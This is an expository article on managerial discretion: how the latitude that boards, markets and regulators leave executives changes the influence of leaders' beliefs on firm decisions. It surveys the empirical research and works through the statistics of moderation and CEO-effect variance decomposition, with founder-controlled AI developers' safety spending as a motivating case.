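# Managerial discretion and the influence of leaders' beliefs in founder-controlled firms and AI developers

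## What is managerial discretion, and how can it change the influence of a leader's beliefs?

Managerial discretion is the range of choices open to an executive, given the constraints of the industry, the organisation and the executive's own abilities. Management researchers use the concept to explain why some chief executives greatly affect their companies while others, just as able and opinionated, have little effect. The concept also implies that the more room boards, markets and regulators leave an executive, the more the executive's own views should influence what the firm does. This matters for any firm whose founder can outvote everyone else. It now also matters in practice at the companies that train the most capable AI models, where a few leaders decide how much staff, computing power and money go to making those models safe.

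### Whether executives or environments steer firms

By the late 1970s, two schools of organisation theory disagreed about whether executives steer their firms. Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who set out the theory of population ecology in 1977, thought that they mostly do not. *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015), a review of the empirical research, lists the pressures that population ecologists thought kept firms from changing. Inside the firm, investments in plant and in staff whose skills do not transfer make it hard to change course. Outside, legal and financial barriers make it hard to enter or leave a market, information is limited, and the firm has to remain legitimate to those it deals with. On this view, an industry changes mainly because firms poorly suited to their environment fail and better-suited ones replace them.

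Strategic choice theorists thought that managers do influence the direction of their firms. John Child argued in 1972 that the people who hold power in a firm choose its structure, its markets and even its performance standards. The disagreement over managers' influence was part of a wider debate about whether human conduct is determined or freely chosen. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, sorted theories of organisation partly by their position on that question. They identified four schools and six debates among them, which scholars had tended to conduct separately.

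Some evidence already supported a less absolute answer. Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor had found in 1972 that leaders' influence on results differed between industries, and that the quality of management mattered less in established companies than in new or recently merged ones. In 1987 Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein developed a model of this variation, in a chapter they called a bridge between polar views of organisations. They defined discretion as "latitude of managerial action" and treated it as a matter of degree. On this view, population ecology is roughly right about firms whose executives have almost no latitude, and strategic choice is roughly right about firms whose executives have a great deal. Most firms lie between these extremes, so the useful question is how much latitude a given executive has and why.

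The model also limited the scope of an earlier theory of Hambrick's. In 1984, he and Phyllis Mason proposed upper echelons theory, which holds that executives cannot take in everything about a complex situation, so they interpret it through their experience and values. Hambrick (2016), in *Upper Echelons Theory*, calls these "highly personalized lenses". If that is right, knowing an executive's experience and values helps to predict the firm's strategy, but only where the executive can choose among strategies. Where discretion is lacking, two executives with quite different outlooks will do much the same thing. For this reason, Bekos and Chari (2026), in *Upper Echelons Theory*, call discretion the first and most notable refinement of the theory.

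### Where discretion comes from

Hambrick and Finkelstein traced discretion to the task environment, the internal organisation and the executive personally.

The task environment is the industry and the outside parties a firm has to deal with. Executives have more latitude where rival products differ widely, the market is growing and demand is volatile. They have less where a few firms dominate, regulation is heavy, or strong suppliers and buyers can press their terms. Bekos and Chari give computers as an example of a high-discretion industry and natural gas as a low one, and it is easy to see why. A gas utility sells much the same product as any other, through pipes it cannot move, often at a price that needs a regulator's approval. A computer maker picks its products, its prices and its customers. (Researchers have since rated whole industries on this scale.)

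Conditions inside a firm can widen or narrow the discretion its industry allows. Large, old organisations have routines and cultures that make change difficult, and insiders whose power depends on the current arrangement may oppose a new one. Heavy past spending on plant and equipment ties a firm to its current products. Spare cash, unused borrowing capacity and available talent give leaders more discretion. In 2015, Wangrow and colleagues cited Google, Microsoft and Intel as firms with enough resources to explore options that poorer firms could not. They added that executives at these firms probably also faced bureaucracies that slowed them down, so the same company can have some conditions that widen discretion and others that narrow it.

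The executive's own contribution is the least obvious of the three. It includes tolerance for ambiguity, the ability to handle complex problems, a power base within the firm, and locus of control, which is whether people believe that events depend on their own actions or on luck and outside forces. *(How) Does discretion change over time?* (Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst, 2013) discusses the case of a chief executive who wants to get rid of a business unit. The company could sell the unit to another firm, list it on a stock exchange, put it into a joint venture or close it. An executive who thinks only of selling or closing it has just those two options, even if the board and the market would have tolerated the others.

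Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst build a formal definition on this point. The 1987 chapter had located discretion in courses of action that the executive is aware of and that lie within the "zone of acceptance of powerful parties". They write this as the overlap of two sets:

Managerial discretion = MA ∩ ZoA

Here MA is the set of options the manager is aware of, and ZoA is the set that powerful parties would accept. Suppose the chief executive in the example has thought of a sale, a listing and a closure, while the board and main shareholders would accept a sale, a listing or a joint venture. Discretion then consists of the sale and the listing. It excludes the joint venture, which the executive has not thought of, and the closure, which the board would block. Loosening the constraints on an executive therefore increases discretion only if the executive can think of an option that the constraints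 had ruled out.

This makes the theory hard to test. Hambrick and Finkelstein themselves warned that "the direct measurement of discretion will be extremely difficult". *Managerial Discretion*, a paper from Maynooth University, quotes this warning and argues that researchers should separate the discretion executives perceive from the discretion they actually have. Most studies have instead used industry as a proxy for discretion. Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst object that a measure of context captures only the most discretion any executive could have there, and that using it implicitly assumes all executives see the same options.

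There is still a case for measuring discretion by industry. In the theory, the executive's characteristics are both a source of discretion and the thing whose influence discretion is supposed to strengthen. For instance, Wangrow and colleagues report a 1982 study by Danny Miller and others in which chief executives who believed they controlled events innovated more, took greater risks and departed further from their competitors' strategies. The belief may have produced bold strategies directly, or it may have made these executives notice more options. Running a firm with many options may also have taught them that they were in control. The correlation is compatible with all three explanations. Because an industry rating leaves the executive out, it at least keeps belief and discretion apart, although it will miss much of what makes one executive freer than another in the same industry.

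### Freedom over means and freedom over ends

So far, discretion has meant freedom to choose how to pursue a goal. Economists had used the term since Oliver Williamson's 1963 article *Managerial Discretion and Business Behavior* to mean managers' freedom to pursue goals of their own. Williamson was taking up a question that Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had asked in 1932, which was why we should assume that managers will run a corporation for the shareholders who own it. He later explained in *Microanalytic Business History* that he had assumed managers were often in effective control and maximised their own utility, of which profit was only one source.

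In this model, shareholders and the financial market require a minimum profit, paid out as dividends, and managers who fail to deliver it put their jobs at risk (Koutsoyiannis, 1975, *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion*). Above that minimum, managers can follow their own preferences. Williamson (1972) built the models around what he called "expense preference", a liking for certain kinds of spending beyond what they add to profit. The standard example is a larger staff than the business needs. The preference doesn't have to be selfish for the mathematics to apply. A manager who, out of conscience, spends more on preventing accidents than the owners want also has an expense preference.

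Williamson also asked what might restrain such managers. Competition in the capital market might, but it had many limits, and competition in the product market was arguably weak wherever one or a few firms dominated. He later came to think that firms had partly solved the problem themselves by splitting into divisions under a head office that monitored results and moved money to better uses. This structure could plausibly restrain the heads of divisions, but it is less obvious how it would restrain whoever runs the head office.

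Shen and Cho (2005), in *Exploring involuntary executive turnover through a managerial discretion framework*, distinguished the two meanings. Latitude of action is the range of courses an executive could take in pursuing the firm's aims. Latitude of objectives is how far an executive can pursue aims that owners or other overseers do not share. Shen and Cho classified the situations in which firms dismiss executives by whether each latitude is high or low. An executive can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, the hired head of a fast-growing software company, with an alert board and pay tied to the share price, may have many strategies to choose from but only one goal. The founder and sole owner of a small regulated utility can choose his own goals, but the regulator will have decided most of what he can do to pursue them.

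Boards can limit either kind of latitude, and they use different tools for each. Ponomareva, Shen and Umans (2019), in *Organizational discretion, board control, and shareholder wealth*, distinguish strategic control, in which the board vets a manager's plans before the firm carries them out, from financial control, in which the board sets pay according to results. Strategic control cuts latitude of action directly: the board may forbid a venture into a new market as too risky, even one that would have paid off. Financial control leaves the choice of means to the manager and tries to bring the manager's aims into line with the shareholders'. Ponomareva and colleagues argue that industry and organisation together set a ceiling on latitude of action, which a controlling board can lower. (Theirs is a conceptual paper, so these are propositions and not findings.)

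Founder control means that a founder, or a group of founders, holds enough votes or board rights to win contested decisions, often through supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. It mainly increases latitude of objectives, because leaders who pursue aims that the other owners do not share usually risk dismissal, and a founder who controls the vote is less exposed to that risk. Founder control also restores any latitude of action that an independent board would have taken away, but on Ponomareva and colleagues' account it can do so only up to the ceiling. A founder's votes do not loosen industry regulation or provide money that the firm lacks.

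The kind of latitude a leader needs also depends on the leader's beliefs. Suppose two leaders both want to spend heavily on safety. One thinks accidents would ruin the company and precaution will pay for itself. She needs only latitude of action, since her shareholders also want the company to survive, and a hired executive with a trusting board could do the same. The other thinks precaution is worth having even if it leaves shareholders poorer. He needs latitude of objectives, and a change in voting rights could determine whether he can carry out his plans. Their safety budgets might look identical for years, until safety and profit openly conflicted.

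### Discretion as a moderator

The claim that discretion strengthens the influence of beliefs has a standard statistical form. Dawson (2014), in *Moderation in management research*, defines a moderator as a variable that affects the strength or nature of the relation between two others. Here the two others are a leader's belief and something the firm does, and discretion is the moderator. In symbols:

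Y = a + bB + cD + e(B×D)

Y is the outcome, such as the share of a budget that goes to safety. B is a score for the leader's belief, such as how serious the leader thinks a danger is, and D is a score for discretion. (A real regression adds an error term for everything else.) The coefficients mean the following:

- a is the outcome when belief and discretion both score zero.
- b is the effect of one more unit of belief where discretion is zero.
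- c is the effect of one more unit of discretion for a leader whose belief score is zero.
- e is the amount by which the effect of belief changes with each added unit of discretion.

Collecting the terms that contain B gives Y = a + cD + (b + eD)B. The effect of belief on the outcome is therefore b + eD, which varies with discretion unless e is zero. If stronger belief pushes the outcome up, the claim under test is that e is greater than zero. If e is zero, beliefs may still affect the outcome through b, but the effect is the same for constrained executives as for free ones. Dawson insists that only the coefficient on the product term can show moderation. Finding a clear relation between belief and outcome among freer executives but not among constrained ones is not enough, because the two groups may differ in size or noise while the underlying effects are the same.

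The coefficient b gives the effect of belief only where discretion is zero, and c gives the effect of discretion only where belief is zero. Reading them as overall effects is a mistake that has become rare in political science, according to a survey of five leading journals from 2006 to 2015 in *How much should we trust estimates from multiplicative interaction models?*. The mistake seems to be more common in management research, where most studies of discretion appear. In *A Marginal Effects Approach to Interpreting Main Effects and Moderation*, Busenbark, Graffin and colleagues (2022) examined published studies and surveyed researchers, and found a great deal of confusion about how a main effect varies with a moderator.

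An illustration with invented numbers makes the point concrete. Suppose a firm's spending on precaution, as a percentage of its budget, is

S = (1−d)E + dL

where E is the spending that outside pressure alone would produce, L is the leader's ideal, and d is discretion on a scale from 0 to 1. With no discretion the firm spends E, and with complete discretion it spends L. Let E be 5%. One leader thinks the danger slight and would like to spend 2%. Another thinks it grave and would like to spend 20%.

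| Discretion (d) | Leader whose ideal is 2% | Leader whose ideal is 20% | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4.4% | 8.0% | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.6% | 17.0% | 14.4 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 18.0 |

The gap between the two firms' spending is always d times the 18 points that separate the leaders' ideals. At d = 0.2 the gap is 3.6 points, and an outsider could easily mistake one firm for the other. At d = 0.8 the gap is 14.4 points, and one firm spends more than six times as much as the other, although neither leader has changed their mind.

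More discretion lowers spending at the first firm and raises it at the second, because it moves each firm away from what outside pressure would produce and towards what its leader wants. The average of the two firms rises with d, from 6.2% to 9.8% between the middle rows, only because the leaders' ideals average 11%, which is above the 5% that outside pressure alone would produce. If the ideals had been 2% and 8%, the average would have stayed at 5% as discretion rose, while the two firms' spending moved further apart.

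The illustration is a special case of the moderation equation. Multiplying out gives S = E − Ed + dL, where L is the belief score and d is discretion, so a is 5, b is 0, c is −5 and e is 1. Discretion cuts spending on precaution by the five points in c only when the leader's ideal is to spend nothing, so c alone does not give the effect of discretion for other leaders.

The formula assumes that both firms face the same outside pressure, which is reasonable for close rivals but less so for firms in different countries or industries. Where pressures differ and leaders agree, discretion brings firms closer together. Two leaders who both want to spend 5%, one under pressure to spend 3% and the other 9%, would spend 3.4% and 8.2% at d = 0.2, but 4.6% and 5.8% at d = 0.8. So discretion widens the gap between firms only when their leaders' preferences differ by more than the outside pressures on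 them. The formula also treats d and L as unrelated, but they may well be related. A founder with unusual convictions has more reason than most to bargain for control before taking investors' money, so the leaders with the most discretion may also tend to be the ones furthest from the norm.

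## Do executives' beliefs and traits shape firms more where executives are freer?

Most published tests find that executives' characteristics are more closely related to what their firms do where the executives have more discretion, but few of those tests measure beliefs. Wangrow and colleagues searched the leading management journals and other highly cited work and found 45 empirical studies that seriously tried to measure top executives' discretion. Fifteen of them tested whether discretion changes the strength of another relationship, and most of the fifteen concern topics such as length of service, the size of the management team, pay and dismissal. The evidence on beliefs comes mainly from a few studies of American chief executives' political donations.

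### How researchers measure discretion

In 1995 Donald Hambrick and Eric Abrahamson asked academics and security analysts to rate how much discretion executives had in each of 17 industries, and then compared the ratings with industry statistics. The raters saw more discretion where markets were growing and where firms spent more on research and advertising. They saw less where firms had more capital tied up in plant and equipment. Regulation and unstable demand, both of which the 1987 theory says affect discretion, made no detectable difference. Seventeen industries are too few to separate seven possible influences with much confidence, so the missing result on regulation is weak evidence that regulation doesn't matter. (Wangrow and colleagues also describe a study of American airlines in which managers chose more efficient strategies once the government had lifted its controls.)

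There is some support for the ratings. In 1997, Abrahamson and Hambrick found that top managers at rival firms used more similar words in low-discretion industries, suggesting that they paid attention to more similar things. But Wangrow and colleagues pointed out that researchers used the 1995 ratings, and variants of the formula behind them, for almost twenty years without anyone repeating the original study on other samples.

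Industry ratings cannot distinguish between executives in the same industry, so many researchers turn to company records. They treat a chief executive as freer if she also chairs the board, or if the firm is small, young or has money to spare. These proxies are easy to collect and fairly objective, but hardly anyone has checked them against a more direct measure, and some can indicate either more or less discretion. In a 1995 study of executive pay under different kinds of ownership, for example, Werner and Tosi put discretion highest at firms where nobody owned more than 5% of the shares, and lower at firms whose owners ran them. That ranking makes sense if discretion means a hired manager's freedom from shareholders, but it is wrong for a founder who is also the main shareholder. Research on CEO power accordingly counts founder status and share ownership as sources of influence. When a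 study reports that discretion strengthened some effect, it is therefore worth checking how the researchers coded ownership.

Asking executives how free they are seems more direct. Carpenter and Golden did roughly this in 1997 with business students, who ran a simulated food company and answered 15 questions about their discretion. Students who thought that outside forces controlled events tended to feel less free. Critics of such questionnaires usually complain that real executives exaggerate. In *How Formal and Informal Institutions of Middle Eastern Countries Influence Managerial Discretion* (2015), Haj Youssef, Christodoulou and Dassler planned to ask management consultants instead, because they thought outsiders would give more reliable answers about chief executives in Saudi Arabia, Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates.

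Exaggeration is a problem because people exaggerate their discretion to different degrees. Gupta, Nadkarni and Mariam (2019) asked 333 marketing professionals to imagine being head of communications at a company and gave them all the same written authority. The participants differed widely in how much freedom they thought the job gave them, and the more narcissistic ones thought it gave them more. A questionnaire about discretion therefore partly measures the respondent's personality, whereas an industry rating keeps discretion and personality separate.

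Links between how free managers feel and how well their firms perform are also hard to interpret. *Perceived managerial discretion and firm performance*, a survey of 169 top managers in China, found that managers who felt freer ran better-performing firms in highly competitive markets but worse-performing ones in markets with little competition. In the competitive markets, freedom may have helped managers improve performance, or good performance may have made them feel freer.

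In *The concept of managerial discretion in corporate governance*, Andersen (2017) argues that governance researchers should drop the concept. Andersen's main objection is that nobody has developed a measure covering all three of Hambrick and Finkelstein's sources of discretion (the task environment, the organisation and the executive) and tested it for reliability and validity. Andersen adds that the research gives owners and boards no advice on how much discretion to give their top managers.

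Haj Youssef and Teng (2019), in *Reaffirming the importance of managerial discretion in corporate governance*, replied that Andersen had overlooked the expert panels, which measure discretion directly, first for industries and later for countries. They also faulted Andersen for leaving out a fourth source of discretion, a firm's national culture and laws. Andersen published a rejoinder the same year, calling the concept an intangible "black box" and questioning whether it needed more dimensions. In a second reply, *Managerial discretion and corporate governance*, Haj Youssef and Teng (2021) drew on 93 studies to argue that researchers had established the concept's validity, but they conceded that reliance on proxies had made its measurement something of a black box.

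Andersen seems to be right on the narrow point. A panel's rating of the computer industry, or of Germany, gives no information about a particular board or chief executive, so it covers only one of the three sources of discretion. Wangrow and colleagues had already asked for a composite measure in 2015. The concept can still be useful without one, because researchers can test whether chief executives' politics matter less under a strong board without measuring everything else that constrains them. But they can't add the constraints up without a common scale, so they can't say whether a founder with most of the votes in a heavily regulated industry is freer overall than a hired executive in an unregulated one.

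### Tenure, dominance and overconfidence

The best-known early test is *Top Management Team Tenure and Organizational Outcomes* (Finkelstein and Hambrick, 1989), a working paper that became a journal article the next year. Finkelstein and Hambrick examined executives' length of service at 100 firms in computers, chemicals and natural gas distribution, which they took to offer high, medium and low discretion respectively. They expected long-serving teams to keep familiar strategies and stay close to what the rest of their industry was doing. According to Wangrow and colleagues, tenure was more strongly associated with both tendencies in computers than in the other two industries.

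The results for financial performance were less consistent. Firms with longer-serving teams had results closer to the industry average in computers, but further from it in the medium-discretion industry. If more discretion simply strengthened a general tendency, the relation in the medium-discretion industry should have been weaker than in computers, not reversed.

Tenure is also a fairly indirect measure of what executives think. A team that has served for fifteen years may be committed to its methods, or it may have survived because its methods suited the market. Discretion takes only three values in this study, one for each industry. The computer industry of the time differed from gas distribution in growth, technology, the age of its firms and much else, and any of these differences might explain the stronger relation. Studying more firms from the same three industries would not have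 helped to show which explanation was right.

Haleblian and Finkelstein (1993), in *Top Management Team Size, CEO Dominance, and Firm Performance*, studied how the performance of 47 firms varied with the size of the management team and with how far the chief executive dominated it. Both were related to performance where discretion was high but not where it was low. This seems to fit the theory, but it is the kind of comparison Dawson warns about, and with so few firms the difference could easily be chance.

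Wangrow and colleagues' tables also include studies in which the predicted effects did not appear. In 2013, Messersmith and others found that industry growth changed the relation between top management team turnover and performance in the opposite direction from the one they had predicted. Industry complexity and instability made no significant difference. Instability has generally been a poor predictor. It was unrelated to the panel's ratings in 1995, was not significantly related to discretion in Finkelstein's 2009 study of executive pay, and did not work as a moderator in a 2005 study of personnel practices, although the other three industry measures did.

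The largest test concerns overconfidence. Li and Tang (2010), in *CEO hubris and firm risk taking in China*, used surveys of 2,790 manufacturers from the year 2000. They scored a chief executive's hubris by comparing the executive's own assessment of the firm's performance over the previous half-year with its actual return on assets. Executives who overrated their firms were more likely to take risks such as investing in new technology, and HKUST's *Overconfident CEOs and Firm Risk Taking* (2011), a university summary of the study, lists the conditions that altered this link:

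- It was stronger where the chief executive also chaired the board and where the firm spent more on research and development.
- It was stronger in markets that were growing, competitive and varied, or uncertain.
- It was weaker in older firms, in larger firms and where the chief executive was a political appointee.
- State ownership also weakened it, though less markedly.

All of these results are in the direction the theory predicts, including the one for market uncertainty, which performed very poorly elsewhere. Li and Tang's study is probably the best support for the general claim, because it covers many different sources of discretion and has a large sample.

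The hubris score can be misleading when a firm has just spent heavily on new technology, because its return on assets will often be poor for a while. If its chief executive thinks the firm is doing well because the investment is on track, the formula counts that opinion as hubris. Some of the relation between hubris and risk-taking could therefore come from how accountants treat investment. This would probably matter most in firms that spend a lot on research, one of the groups in which Li and Tang found the link strongest. It seems less likely to explain the results for political appointees or for chief executives who chair their boards.

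Tang, Qian and colleagues (2015) later studied data from 2001 to 2010 on large American companies (the S&P 1500). They related chief executives' hubris to corporate social responsibility, meaning what a firm does for employees, communities and the environment beyond its ordinary business. They argued that hubris leads to fewer responsible activities and more irresponsible ones, and found the relation weaker in firms that depended more on others for resources. This constraint comes from outside the firm, and a chief executive's power within the company does not remove it.

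### Political and other beliefs

Overconfidence is a belief about the executive's own success. Beliefs about what a company owes to other people bear more directly on how much it will spend on precaution. Researchers usually study these beliefs through political donations, which American law makes public.

Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, used ten years of political donations to place 249 chief executives on a scale from conservative to liberal. As they predicted, liberals did more on social responsibility, and the difference was larger where the chief executive had more power. Where chief executives had less power than their boards, their politics were only weakly related to their companies' records. Of the interaction studies, this is the most relevant to founder control because it measures both executives' values and who can overrule whom.

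Gupta, Nadkarni and Mariam (2019) studied a similar belief but looked for discretion in the executive's own personality. Their sample had 1,282 yearly observations of 302 Fortune 500 chief executives from 2001 to 2008. They scored ideology from 0 (conservative) to 1 (liberal) by combining four proportions, such as the share of a person's donations that went to Democrats. To measure personality, they removed company names and logos from videos of the executives and had students with some training in psychology rate them, three for narcissism and three others for extraversion.

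The reasoning was that narcissists overestimate how much they can get away with and so ignore opposition, while extraverts are good at talking people round. Either trait should let a chief executive's politics through. The researchers tested this on two outcomes, social responsibility (which liberals should favour) and large job cuts (which conservatives should be readier to make), and three of their four predictions came out:

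| | Effect of liberal views on social responsibility | Effect of conservative views on job cuts |
|---|---|---|
| More extraverted chief executive | Stronger | Stronger |
| More narcissistic chief executive | Stronger | No significant difference |

Among liberal chief executives, extraverts' companies scored an estimated 1.04 points higher on social responsibility than introverts' companies, or almost one standard deviation. The equivalent gap for narcissism was 0.50 points. Conservative extraverts cut an estimated 714 more jobs a year than conservative introverts. The product of ideology and personality was statistically significant, which is the evidence for moderation. The gaps alone don't show moderation, because extraverts might score higher whatever their politics.

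This result supports the idea that some people are better than others at turning their beliefs into company policy. It is less informative about boards, markets and regulators. To isolate personality, the researchers controlled for whether the chief executive chaired the board, the executive's share ownership and tenure, and the proportion of outside directors. They did not report whether these factors changed the influence of ideology. The 2013 study is more informative about what happens when a founder gains voting control.

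Researchers have also tested commitment to the status quo, roughly the belief that the firm's current strategy and leadership are right. McClelland, Liang and Barker inferred it in 2010 from chief executives' letters. In high-discretion industries, stronger commitment went with worse later accounting results, but the researchers found no evidence that low discretion changed this relation. Stock market valuations fit the theory better, since stronger commitment went with higher valuations in low-discretion industries and lower ones in high-discretion industries.

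Charitable giving is perhaps the closest thing in this literature to spending on safety for its own sake. Buchholtz, Amason and Rutherford surveyed chief executives in 1999 about their firms' resources, their discretion over donations and managers' values. Richer firms gave more, apparently because spare resources gave managers more discretion. When the researchers added values to the analysis, values had a moderately significant effect and discretion no longer had one. This may mean that discretion affects giving mostly by letting managers' values influence the budget. However, the researchers tested a causal chain (resources, then discretion, then values, then giving), not whether values matter more where discretion is greater.

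Lesage et al. (2024) argue that liberal chief executives launch more environmentally friendly products and that power strengthens this tendency. But the link between a chief executive's politics and the company's conduct is in some doubt. Gupta, Nadkarni and Mariam cite a 2016 study by Petrenko and others in which ideology did not predict social responsibility, and a 2017 study by Chin and Semadeni with mixed results on executive pay. Partly because of these conflicting findings, Gupta et al. looked for factors that strengthen or weaken the link.

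One possible reason for the conflict is that the chief executive's politics reflect those of the whole organisation. Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017), in *Red, blue, and purple firms*, measured organisations' ideology from employees' political donations and found that liberal-leaning companies did more on social responsibility. The relation was stronger in companies that relied heavily on their staff and in those whose chief executive had been with the organisation longer. A liberal workforce may want both a liberal leader and liberal policies, in which case the leader's donations would predict the policies even if the leader had no influence over them.

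All these studies of politics place executives on a single left–right scale. How seriously a leader takes a particular danger is a narrower belief, and it is hard to know whether it would influence a company more or less than general politics does. It should better predict decisions about that danger, but a general political outlook affects hundreds of small decisions, so its influence may be easier to see in a company's overall record.

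### Why the interaction is hard to detect

Even with perfect measures, a study needs far more firms to show that discretion changes the influence of a belief than to show that the belief has some influence on average. Suppose a researcher has N firms, half with free executives and half with constrained ones, and half the leaders in each set hold the belief. That makes four groups of N/4 firms. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome within each group.

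To estimate the average effect of the belief, the researcher compares the N/2 firms whose leaders hold it with the N/2 whose leaders do not. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

To estimate the interaction, the researcher works out the effect of belief among free executives, does the same among constrained ones, and subtracts one from the other. This calculation uses four averages, each from only N/4 firms, so its standard error is

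√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The estimate of the interaction is therefore twice as noisy as the estimate of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large, its ratio of size to noise is a quarter of the average effect's. Noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of firms, so the researcher needs 4² = 16 times as many firms to detect the interaction as reliably as the average effect.

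The next table gives examples of sample sizes that provide an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. This requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. Effects are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Effect of belief, constrained executives | Effect of belief, free executives | Average effect | Interaction | Firms needed for the average effect | Firms needed for the interaction |
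|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 196 | 3,136 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 196 | 784 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 196 | 196 |

In the first row, the belief has two-thirds more influence among free executives than among constrained ones. That difference would be important in practice, but finding it reliably takes 3,136 firms, and of the samples described above only Li and Tang's comes close. With around 250 chief executives, a researcher has a good chance of finding the interaction only if the belief has almost no influence among constrained executives, as in the last row. Following the same people for several years adds less information than studying new people, because a chief executive's personality and politics change little from one year to the next. Gupta, Nadkarni and Mariam's 1,282 observations therefore provide much less information than 1,282 separate executives would.

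Poor measurement also shrinks the estimated interaction between beliefs and discretion. If 80% of the variation in a belief score and 60% of the variation in a discretion score reflect real differences, then only about 48% of the variation in their product does, assuming the two are unrelated and centred on their averages. The estimated interaction would be about half its true size. The 60% figure may be generous, given how researchers measure discretion.

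For these reasons, a null result from a small sample is poor evidence against the theory. Significant results from small samples need caution too, because only an estimate that is large by luck will reach significance. The true interaction between ideology and extraversion may well be smaller than the 2019 figures. Researchers who try many sources of discretion and several outcomes will also find some interactions by chance, although chance would not easily produce a pattern as consistent as Li and Tang's.

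### When boards choose like-minded leaders

A larger sample would not remove selection bias. Boards choose chief executives, and presumably often choose people who agree with them. The company would then act on the board's views, and the chief executive's views would match its actions without having caused them. This could produce a false average effect of belief and, if boards give more power to the executives they agree with, a false interaction between belief and power.

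Suppose, as an extreme case, that every firm carries out the policy its board wants, P, so that Y = P. Where the chief executive shares the board's view (B = P), the board also makes that person its chair, and a researcher records high discretion (D = 1). Elsewhere the board keeps the two posts separate (D = 0), and the chief executive's belief is unrelated to P. The slope of Y on B is then one among executives who hold both posts and zero among the others. In the moderation equation, b = 0 and e = 1. The researcher would report that beliefs matter only where executives are free, although no chief executive in the example has influenced the outcome.

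No real board is so strict, but a milder version of the rule would push the estimate in the same direction. The 2013 finding on power and ideology is open to this objection because chief executives tend to gain power when their boards are happy with them.

Something similar could happen between industries. A gas utility can hire almost any competent person as its leader, but a firm with many possible strategies has good reason to hire someone who believes in the one it has chosen. Wangrow and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Datta and Rajagopalan in which new chief executives in fast-growing industries were younger and had spent less time at the firm. The firms whose results improved most after the change also seemed to have matched the new leader more closely to industry conditions. So firms appear to consider their industry when they choose a leader.

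Gupta, Nadkarni and Mariam found that a company's earlier record on social responsibility or job cuts did not predict the personality of its next chief executive. But a board could ignore extraversion and still prefer a candidate who shared its politics. The study's measure of ideology also relies on political donations over the ten years before each year studied. For a long-serving chief executive, that period includes years in the job, so some of the donations may reflect what the company needed from politicians.

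*Selection or Socialization* (Hudson, 2025) tested selection more directly, but only among executives who work under the chief executive. Across 823 American firms over 21 years, strongly partisan chief executives had management teams that were more alike politically. Hudson found only weak evidence that companies recruited like-minded people. Instead, executives already in the team drifted towards the chief executive's politics. This counts somewhat against the idea that selection explains everything, and suggests one way a leader's beliefs could spread through a company. The findings do not cover how boards choose the chief executive, where the objection is strongest.

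A better test would follow the same executive as the constraints changed. Quigley and Hambrick (2012) came close by studying new chief executives whose predecessors stayed on as chair of the board. Firms sold fewer businesses, moved less money between activities and lost fewer senior managers while the predecessor remained than after the predecessor left. The choice of successor cannot explain the difference, because the successor was the same person throughout. The timing of the predecessor's departure might explain it, if predecessors tend to leave once the board is ready for change. The study also did not measure what the successors believed, so it shows that they made more changes once the predecessor had left, but not that they had wanted those changes all along.

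The deregulation of American airlines offers another approach, because managers' new freedom came from the government rather than from boards that might have granted it to managers they agreed with. Goll, Johnson and Rasheed (2008) compared the industry before and after deregulation. They found that top managers' age, education and length of service were related to their airlines' strategies only after deregulation. But boards could still hire new managers after the change, and an airline that had decided to compete on price may have looked for managers who already wanted to.

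## Do chief executives account for more of a firm's results where they are freer?

The CEO effect is the share of the differences in firms' results that researchers can statistically attribute to who the chief executive is. To estimate it, researchers need only company accounts and a record of who ran each firm when, so they don't have to measure what executives think, which is hard. If the theory of discretion is right, the effect should be larger where executives are freer, and it tends to be, whether researchers compare industries, countries or decades. But luck is hard to tell from leadership in these calculations, and luck probably also matters most where executives are freer.

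### How researchers split up differences in profit

Most estimates come from variance decomposition. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and a decomposition divides it among its possible sources. Suppose that four invented firms each change their chief executive after the second year, and that these are their profits as a percentage of assets:

| Firm | Industry | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
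|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Software | 20 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| B | Software | 6 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| C | Gas | 14 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| D | Gas | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The average is 10% and the variance is 20. The researcher accounts for the variance one source at a time:

1. Year: the four firms together average 11% in years 1 and 3 and 9% in years 2 and 4. Each is one point from the mean, which contributes 1² = 1, or 5% of the variance.
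2. Industry: software averages 12% and gas 8%. This contributes 2² = 4, or 20%.
3. Firm: A averages 15%, three points above its industry, and B averages 9%, three points below. C and D differ from their industry by the same amount, so the contribution is 3² = 9, or 45%.
4. Chief executive: A averages 17% under its first chief executive and 13% under its second, two points either side of its own average. The other firms also move by two points either way, which contributes 2² = 4, or 20%.
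5. The remaining 2, or 10%, is unexplained.

The CEO effect in this example is 20%. *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) gives a typical breakdown for real American firms, attributing 4% of the variation in performance to the year, 12% to the industry, 19% to the firm and 13% to the chief executive, with 52% unexplained.

The size of the CEO effect depends on the order of the steps. If the chief executive came before the industry and the firm, the effect in the example would be 85%, because each executive's average also reflects the firm and its industry. Putting the chief executive last is the cautious choice, but it attributes to the firm anything that stays the same when leaders change.

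The CEO effect measures a leader's total influence on results, whatever the reason for it. The table would look the same whether Firm A's first chief executive was more able than the second, better connected, or more willing to skimp on maintenance. A leader who greatly increased spending on precaution and paid for it by cutting advertising might leave profit unchanged, and so add nothing to the effect. The effect also depends on how much leaders differ. If every board in an industry hired the same sort of person, the CEO effect would be close to zero however free those people were. The theory predicts a larger CEO effect among freer executives, but finding one would not show that beliefs caused it.

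### How much of the effect is luck?

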